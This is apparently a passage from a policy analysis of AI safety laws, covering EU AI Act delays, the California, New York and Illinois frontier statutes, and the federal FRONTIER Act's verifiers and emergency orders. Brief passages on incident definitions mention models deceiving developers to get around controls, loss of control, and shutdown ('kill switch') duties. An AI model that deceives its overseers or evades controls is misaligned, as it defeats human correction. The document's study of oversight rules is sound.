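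The AI Office employs about 125 people, which Benifei considers far too few. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Access to models is another problem. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the United States restricted its export.

By early December 2026, four months into Touzet's six, public reports described requests for information and some replies, but no fines or formal model evaluations. The requests so far mostly concern whether companies have carried out the required procedures, which is all that regulators can easily check when the law sets no required level of safety.

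### How the high-risk dates moved

The duties for high-risk systems rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, it has to interpret the Act's general wording itself and hope that regulators agree.

The standards were late, and according to the Omnibus recitals, there were also delays in setting up national authorities and the system for checking products. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained*. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have applied to sensitive uses six months after the Commission decided that standards or other adequate support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. They would have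 applied to regulated products twelve months after that decision, and no later than 2 August 2028.

The final law dropped the condition and kept the two latest dates as fixed deadlines. That delays the duties by sixteen months for sensitive uses and by twelve for products. The Commission had also proposed giving existing systems until February 2027 to mark AI-generated content, but lawmakers shortened this to December 2026.

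Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they disagreed about the list of regulated products. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the text on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. If it had taken effect after 2 August, the original date would have applied in the meantime. For months, companies had to prepare for two possible deadlines sixteen months apart. American carmakers, by contrast, had learned of their 1975 suspension more than a year before the model year began.

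The Omnibus also moved most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment made the law tougher in other areas. Besides the new bans, it gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can now impose daily penalties on companies that obstruct its investigations of those systems.

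### The arguments for and against the delay

The EU mainly argues that companies shouldn't have to comply before they can find out what compliance requires. Starting on time would have raised their costs, and national authorities might have interpreted the same requirement differently. The recitals present the delay as a way to make the law workable without lowering its level of protection.

The argument is especially strong for regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own goods if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer can do this for a product containing high-risk AI only if standards or official "common specifications" also cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor, and the system for approving assessors was also late. A company with a safe product could therefore have had no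 practical way to certify it.

This reasoning fits sensitive uses less well, even though they got the longer postponement. The Act's list of categories for approving assessors includes only biometric systems among those uses, so a shortage of assessors can't explain a delay for software that screens job applicants, for example.

A stronger objection is that the delay will last much longer than sixteen months for some systems released before the new dates. The Act exempts a high-risk system already on the market unless its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model on the old terms. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to meet them from the start. Many of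 these exemptions may not last, because software changes often, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The postponement also hurt companies that had prepared for August 2026, because they paid for compliance before their competitors had to. The Omnibus sets no interim requirements for high-risk systems, whereas American carmakers had to meet interim requirements during their suspension. The EU could probably have kept some simpler duties on schedule, such as logging what a system does, while it waited for the more technical standards. Other laws, including those on data protection, still apply to these systems during the delay.

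Some delay was reasonable, since public authorities had failed to do their part on time. It is harder to justify postponing the main high-risk duties together and also extending the exemption for older systems.

### Whether the new dates can hold

Late guidance does not always delay a start date. The Act required the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models to be ready by 2 May 2025. The code appeared ten weeks late, but the duties for those models still began as scheduled on 2 August 2025, 23 days after its publication.

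Several differences made that easier. Companies could show compliance by other means and had a year before they risked a fine. The duties also bind far fewer companies than the high-risk rules, and the largest of these companies can afford to work out their own methods. Finally, the Commission itself organised the drafting of the code, whereas it depends on outside organisations for the high-risk standards.

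The Omnibus sets deadlines for much of the Commission's work. The Commission must publish, by 1 August 2027, guidelines on how the Act fits with product laws and, by 2 September 2027, guidance on monitoring systems after their release. Assessors already approved under product laws must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin.

The regulation sets no such deadline for the standards. The Commission must request, "without undue delay", further standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together, but the standards organisations have no deadline for delivering them. According to a recital, the Commission should also have supporting measures in place "in due time", but recitals don't create duties. If the standards are late again, there could be pressure to postpone the new dates as well.

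The Commission's original proposal would have reduced this risk by delaying the duties until the standards were ready, but no later than set dates. But companies would not have known exactly when their duties began. Companies also help write the standards, so some could have gained if that work went slowly. Fixed dates remove the uncertainty as long as people believe them, but the EU has now shown that it will move them within a week of the deadline.

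Finishing the technical rules before fixing the date, or having a substitute ready, would be more reliable. England put its 2040 limit on fine particles and the detailed rules for measuring them in the same regulations. The AI Act allows common specifications to stand in for missing standards, but the recitals list those specifications as late too, so companies had no substitute when they needed one.

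## Start dates and audits in California, New York and Illinois

The European Union postponed its high-risk rules because the technical standards were late. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, needed no such standards because it lets each developer write its own safety framework. It took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although two of the Illinois duties don't start until 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes all three laws as versions of one template.

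The table's Illinois dates come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The California entries come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and most of the New York entries come from National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

| Duty | Who is bound | California | New York | Illinois |
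|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 1 January 2026, within 15 days | 1 January 2027, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027, within 72 hours |
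| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | No duty | 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | 1 January 2027, then every year |
| Hire an independent auditor | Large frontier developers | No duty | No duty | 1 January 2028, then every year |
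| Maximum civil penalty | See below | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Every date in the table is a start date. Developers must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but none of the three laws sets a level to which they must reduce it by a given year.

The penalties are small for large developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue, and a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6%. Under the EU AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of revenue. In California and Illinois, the main penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report a critical safety incident, but the state can't use that clause to fine it for failing to do so.

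### Which Illinois duties begin in 2027

Law firms have described the Illinois timetable differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that many substantive duties begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that "certain obligations", including the audit, begin that year. The two firms also give different dates for Governor JB Pritzker's signing of the law. Greenberg Traurig's date of 6 July 2026 fits the report by Capitol News Illinois that he signed it on a Monday.

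The enacted text is clear about the duties. Section 99 puts the whole Act into effect on 1 January 2027, and only two of the duties on developers have a later date. From 1 January 2028 a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and must hire an independent auditor each year. The other duties begin in 2027:

- filing a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, and paying a share of what it costs the agency to run the scheme
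- publishing a transparency report before or when releasing a new or substantially modified model
- reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury
- sending the agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the company uses internally
- protecting whistleblowers, and making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

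A large developer without a current disclosure statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

During 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency reports to summarize the risk assessments it made under its safety framework, but won't yet require it to have a framework. This probably won't matter much, because the same companies already need a framework for California and can publish the same document in Illinois. The extra year for frameworks therefore gives them less relief than it appears to, and the audit is the only large new task that Illinois has delayed.

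A company that becomes a large developer in a later year gets a little more time before the audit duty applies. If a frontier developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, because the Act uses revenue from the previous calendar year. It needs a framework on that date, but the audit duty doesn't apply until 90 days later, on 1 April.

### How the audit date moved

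California legislators had tried to require outside audits before Illinois did. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits of developers and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Newsom vetoed it. Its narrower successor, SB 53, gained an audit clause in July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The clause would have applied from 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

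The clause lasted less than two months. Legislators had removed it by the hearing of 11 September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

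New York similarly retreated from a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that version would have required companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists a yearly independent audit among the act's requirements. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. Legislators negotiated some stricter terms back in.

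Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the agreed changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one. New York thus dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases before it took effect. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but does not require an audit.

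Illinois then set the date at 2028, two years earlier than the California committee had thought realistic. Developers and auditors have just under 18 months to prepare after the law's signing, whereas the California clause would have given them more than four years.

I think the earlier date is the better choice. Few companies would have paid for a compliance audit years before they needed one, so a 2030 deadline, meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, might simply have delayed that growth. Legislators can also easily remove a date that far off, because hardly anyone has built a business around it yet. Illinois doesn't need a large auditing industry by 2028, because few developers meet both the computing and the revenue thresholds. The risk is that the first auditors will be inexperienced and will set a low standard that later ones copy.

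Illinois also has no fallback, such as the suspension clause in the 1970 US exhaust limits, if suitable auditors are scarce. A developer that can't find a qualified auditor in 2028 would be in breach, and the Attorney General would have to decide whether to sue. The only alternative is to comply with an equivalent federal law, if Congress passes one and the state accepts it.

California has since considered two other bills on audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits. SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some legal protection in lawsuits over harm. Neither bill, in those versions, required frontier developers to hire an auditor. The bills covered who may check AI systems and what developers gain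 from being checked, which SB 53 had left open.

Auditor registration in California is set for 2029, a year after Illinois developers must start hiring auditors, so the first Illinois audits would begin before California had a register. An executive order in September 2026 brought some deadlines forward by about a year. If California applies the same change to registration, in contrast to the EU's postponement, the register would open in the same year as the first Illinois audits.

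### What an Illinois auditor has to check

An Illinois auditor examines whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act. That section requires developers to have a framework, publish transparency reports, report on internal use and avoid false statements. It also requires them to comply with their own frameworks, so the auditor must compare what the developer promised with what it did. The audit doesn't have to cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

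The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied". It must describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

Several rules protect the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit every year, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Act also requires the auditor to have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, many of whom have probably worked for the companies they would be auditing. The report must disclose such conflicts of interest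 among the audit staff, but the Act doesn't automatically disqualify staff who have them.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may also redact the copies it sends to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company that hires one late in 2028 might not publish anything until 2029.

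#### How a developer could pass while risk rises

Suppose a developer tests whether its models help novices with the steps needed to make a dangerous pathogen. In its framework, the developer promises to add safeguards once novices using a model can complete 50% of the steps. The figures below are invented, but all of the developer's actions are consistent with the Act.

| Year | Steps novices complete with the newest model | Level that triggers extra safeguards | Extra safeguards required | Audit finding |
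|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 50% | None | Complied |
| 2029 | 45% | 50% | None | Complied |
| 2030 | 65% | 70% | None | Complied |

In 2029 the model is more than twice as helpful as the year before, but the company has run its tests, published the results and stayed below its own threshold. Early in 2030 it decides that the test exaggerates the real danger and raises the threshold to 70%. The Act allows this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The company then releases its next model without safeguards that the model's score of 65% would have triggered under the old framework. The auditor can't object to the new threshold itself, because under the Act the audit covers only whether the company followed the framework in force.

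There are some limits on this. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if the company's justification was materially false and not made in good faith. Readers of the transparency reports could also see the scores rising, since a large developer must summarise its risk assessment results. Illinois requires those summaries in machine-readable form, which would make trends easier to follow. The summaries might one day provide a baseline for an outcome target, but only if companies used comparable tests, which the Act doesn't require.

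Conversely, a cautious company might promise safeguards at 10%, add them two weeks late and fail its audit, even though its model was safer than any in the table. Breaking its own framework would also expose it to a penalty. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to advise against ambitious promises. England's limit on fine particles doesn't create this incentive, because the body that has to meet the limit can't lower its legal risk by privately choosing an easier one.

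Americans for Responsible Innovation would address the problem with minimum safety requirements and an agency that could turn good industry practice into binding standards. The argument against doing so now is that nobody knows which requirements will still make sense in two years. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a fair reason not to write a test score into a statute, but a weaker reason to let a company loosen its own threshold without outside approval.

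### The first year of SB 53

Little public evidence exists so far on how SB 53 has worked. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, looked at the law about a year after it passed and presents it mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check the claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

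Measured against that aim, checking has barely begun. According to the study, basic questions are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The study also says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Its summary gives no count of incident reports or penalties. Some of its writers have since changed jobs, including one who is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another who is at Anthropic, which has to file them.

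When the law took effect, the Office of Emergency Services had not finished preparing for it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that early in 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system, and that its website gave contact details for companies to use in the meantime. This didn't delay the duty to report, because companies can report incidents by email.

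The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins that summer, which also led to the EU's requests for information, exposed a more serious weakness. It isn't clear that SB 53 required a report on any of them. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered losses of control that caused financial or property damage, but legislators narrowed the definition in the same round of changes that removed the audit.

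In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to tighten the law, a reversal for a company that had opposed the state's 2024 bill. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request suggests that the law's focus on harm that has already occurred leaves out the near misses from which regulators could learn most.

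From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must also advise each year on whether to change the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but under the final law only the legislature can make such changes. In Illinois, the emergency agency's first incident report isn't due until 1 January 2029.

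### New York's preparations

New York has done more than California to set up an enforcement body before its law takes effect. The RAISE Act gives enforcement to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services. In September 2026 Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who will be deputy director for the Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that existing department staff were already working on the law and that more would join in the following weeks and months. Even so, the office hired Gilman only about three months before it had to start supervising some of the world's most technically advanced companies.

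Reports on the registration date differ slightly because registration became possible in November 2026 but the deadline is 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) described a timetable with registration from November and the full set of duties from January. The portal has since opened, and New York's Department of Financial Services has told large developers to register by the January deadline. The state can act against a company that doesn't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

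A new research centre at Binghamton University, part of New York's state university system, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. It has $55 million in donations and capital. The centre could give New York some outside scrutiny by reviewers whom the developers don't choose, without an audit duty. How much it learns will depend on the access companies give it. On 17 November the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

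Hochul is already considering additions to the Act, including a required "kill switch", an emergency mechanism to isolate or shut down a model that is out of control. California's 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made them disclose whether they could. A shutdown duty would be closer to an outcome target than anything now in the three state laws, because an inspector could order a test and time how long the model took to stop.

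## Federal bills and company drafts in the United States

The three state laws make a developer follow its own safety framework, but none of them requires a check on whether the framework is good enough. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outside bodies would judge whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill would also override most of what California, New York and Illinois now require.

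### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte's office invited comments on 4 June in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft's most contested part would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

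Eight days after the draft appeared, the Trump administration used existing export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, explains that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. LawAI calls the episode a de facto licensing regime and uses it to argue for federal legislation.

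The sponsors then split up their draft, which would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with these changes:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Revenue and AI spending over three years, in tiers |
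| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Reports when death or serious injury is an imminent risk | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Audits every six months by licensed verifiers | Yearly compliance audits for large developers, plus assessments by licensed verifiers for very large ones |
| State laws overridden | Those on how companies develop AI models | Those on disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports |
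| Length of the override | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No end date |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

The June draft used California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, while the July bill uses the 72-hour deadline of New York and Illinois. The July bill overrides less state law than the draft did, but does so permanently. The draft's protection for whistleblowers included double back pay, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The July bill omits this protection, but the omission matters less because whistleblowing isn't among the subjects on which the bill lists state law as overridden.

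The bill also defines critical safety incidents more broadly than California does. Any loss of control of a frontier model counts, even if nobody is hurt, so the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of summer 2026 would probably have required reports.

### Who the bill would cover

The FRONTIER Act sorts companies into three tiers. It counts the revenue and AI spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months:

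- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a frontier model.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The bill defines "large" differently from the state laws. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI while earning $60 million over three years would be large under the bill but not in California. But the top tier's revenue condition exempts some companies. One that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would not need a licensed verifier, however dangerous its models were. A sponsor quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says tying coverage to AI investment spares smaller innovators red tape.

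Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the computing, revenue and spending thresholds every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to consider advances in efficiency, which let companies train a dangerous model with less computing. That is a reason to lower the computing threshold, but only Congress could do so.

### The test for acceptable risk

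Section 2 of the bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The thresholds of deaths and damage for a catastrophe are the same as in California's law. The bill gives no formula, but one natural reading is:

Probability × size of benefits > probability × size of the catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation

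Suppose a model is certain to bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe that does $1 trillion in damage. On this reading, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. If its benefits doubled, that limit would rise to 20%.

This is an outcome standard because it concerns the remaining danger rather than the procedures a company followed. It has no number, baseline or final date, so it isn't a dated target like England's limit on fine particles. It also doesn't tighten over time and, as the example shows, could loosen as models become more useful. A developer could also skip a cheap safeguard if its model's benefits already outweighed the risk.

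Verifiers could read the definition more strictly, for instance by giving extra weight to rare but enormous harms, but two careful verifiers could then reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The advantage of such a loose test is that it won't become obsolete when researchers find better ways to measure risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier approach, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law.

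### How a verifier would judge a developer

The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations" to apply the test to very large developers. The process has four steps:

1. An applicant submits a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, and how they will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary can license it only if it is independent of the AI industry and its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses pass the test.
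2. A very large developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months the verifier reports to the developer and the department at the same time. It identifies any failure to reach the acceptable level and recommends corrections.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and the department receives both the findings and this opinion.

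Unlike an Illinois auditor, a licensed verifier would have to assess whether the framework was adequate, so it could object if a developer loosened its own threshold and then released a more dangerous model. Developers in the middle tier would face only a yearly compliance audit, which the bill describes in nearly the same terms as the Illinois law.

The developer chooses its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed the test, unless the verifier showed that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had failed to carry out.

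Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The immunity might help a new industry start, but people harmed by a careless assessment could not sue the verifier.

### The deadlines

Almost every date in the bill is a start date or a reporting deadline:

| Who | Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | On or before release | Publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model |
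| | 72 hours after there is reason to believe an incident has occurred | Report it to the department |
| | 24 hours after discovery | Tell law enforcement if death or serious injury is an imminent risk |
| Large developers | One year after enactment* | Publish and follow a framework, register with the department and hire a compliance auditor |
| | Every year after that | Review the framework, renew the registration and repeat the audit |
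| | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Send the department a summary of risks from internal use |
| | Within 30 days | Justify a material change to the framework; publish a summary and redacted copy of an audit report |
| Very large developers | One year after the department first licenses a verifier with room for a client* | Hire a licensed verifier |
| | 14 days after an assessment | Answer the verifier's recommendations |
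| | 30 days after an assessment | Report to the department and publish a summary and redacted copy |
| | 7 days after a supplemental report | Answer the verifier |
| | 21 days after a supplemental report | Report to the department |
| Licensed verifiers | Every six months or more often | Submit an assessment |
| | 7 days after finding that an earlier assessment no longer holds | Submit a supplemental report |
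| | 7 days after a developer's answer | Say whether its response is adequate |
| | 72 hours after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Commerce Department | 180 days after enactment | Issue rules on frameworks, verifiers and which modifications count; open channels for reports |
| | Every year | Review the rules on frameworks |
| | Every two years | Review the coverage thresholds |
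| | 1 January 2028, then yearly | Report to Congress on incidents |

\* Or 90 days after the company first enters that tier, if this is later.

The department has no deadline for licensing the first verifier, and the duty to hire one would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due by 30 June and the frameworks by 1 January 2028. If the department then licensed its first verifier on 1 October 2027, existing very large developers would have until 1 October 2028 to hire one. Their first assessments might not arrive until April 2029.

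The European Commission's original plan for high-risk AI also delayed duties until support was ready, but it set a latest date for them to take effect. The American bill sets no such date, though it requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report each year on whether there are enough verifiers.

### Stopping a model

The bill also contains a risk trigger with no calendar date. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could by order suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the department served it on the company, and the Secretary could skip advance notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it.

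This provisional order would normally last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could then renew it only by making a new finding. A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was unlawful or arbitrary.

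Under the bill, this would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If that was the reason for the June order against Anthropic, the bill would have made that use of export controls unlawful.

Breaking an emergency order could bring a fine of $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if the breach was wilful. For most other duties the maximum is $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million, ten times New York's or Illinois's highest penalty for a single violation. Operating without a current registration would cost $10,000 a day. The bill's fines for not reporting incidents apply to the smallest tier too, unlike California's main penalty clause. Both the federal government and state attorneys general who opted in could sue.

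### The gap left by overriding state law

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at state laws such as California's, New York's and Illinois's, although a court might read "new" as exempting existing duties.

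The override has no delayed start, but large developers would not need a federal framework until a year after enactment. If the sponsors' reading is right, California could not enforce its own framework duty in the meantime. A company could then withdraw its public commitments for most of a year without breaching either law, although customers and investors might object. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one began.

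### Does the bill require adequate safety?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that wanted minimum requirements added to the state laws, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address frontier risks adequately. ARI may have written this before the FRONTIER Act appeared, but the bill is still a good test of the claim.

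Section 5 of the bill sets no penalty for failing its test of acceptable mitigation. It defines acceptable mitigation and has an outside judge apply the definition, but its penalty clause covers only the duties to hire a verifier, give it access, answer its findings, accept extra assessments and publish the results.

Suppose a verifier finds in March that a developer's model makes serious cyberattacks too easy, and recommends restricting access to it. The developer replies within 14 days that it intends to restrict access next year. The verifier calls this inadequate, and the developer sends that opinion to the department and publishes the assessment on time. The developer has met every deadline, and the bill sets no fine for leaving the model as it is. The department could order another assessment, but it could stop the model only if the danger became imminent.

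A government lawyer could reply that Section 5 refers to "corrective action obligations" and that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the section, although the section never clearly creates such an obligation. The lawyer could also point out that the Under Secretary must write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, so it may not apply to developers.

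The rules on frameworks are uncertain too. Trahan's summary says that frameworks must meet the department's minimum requirements, but the section requiring companies to have a framework doesn't mention them. The requirements would presumably still bind developers, but a company could argue that the section's fines cover only breaches of the section itself.

So ARI's claim is right about the duty on developers but understates the bill's effect. A published finding that a company had failed a federal safety test would be embarrassing, and people harmed later could use it in court, since the immunity protects verifiers, not developers. Still, a company willing to accept bad publicity could continue. Fathom, which supports the bill, asks for powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The simplest way to provide them would be to add the test itself to the duties that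 carry fines.

California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned unreasonably risky releases, which was closer to what ARI wanted.

### ARI's rising floor

ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for their safety frameworks in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

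The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle but could never lower the level of safety they provide. It could relax a technical rule if better science made the same protection cheaper. It would consider the measures that developers had already proved feasible, but could also require more. The standards could therefore require new technology, as the 1970 exhaust limits did. If one company demonstrated stronger safeguards, the government could respond by requiring them of its rivals.

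Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies from the start, because ARI thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Private verifiers could later help check whether companies follow their frameworks, but only the government would decide whether the frameworks were adequate. As verifiers took over more of the checking, they would lose any protection from lawsuits, whereas immunity under the FRONTIER Act would last.

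The blueprint would also require each company to disclose every three months how far it has automated its own AI research, and to report any large change within four business days. ARI wants these reports because it thinks automated research could make models improve faster than the regulator can revise its standards.

ARI's blueprint is the proposal closest to the climate laws, since each cycle would work somewhat like an interim target that the next one can't weaken. But the UK's carbon budgets lead to a fixed result in 2050, while ARI's standards have no final level to reach. The scheme would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which is too soon for any target that meets the UK Environment Act's 15-year test for "long-term". ARI's blueprint, the FRONTIER Act and the developer duties in Anthropic's framework all lack a safety outcome for a particular year.

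ARI would let states go beyond the federal minimum. Complying with federal law would satisfy a state duty only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

### The companies' proposals

According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. ARI counts the blueprint among the proposals that don't require adequate safety practices.

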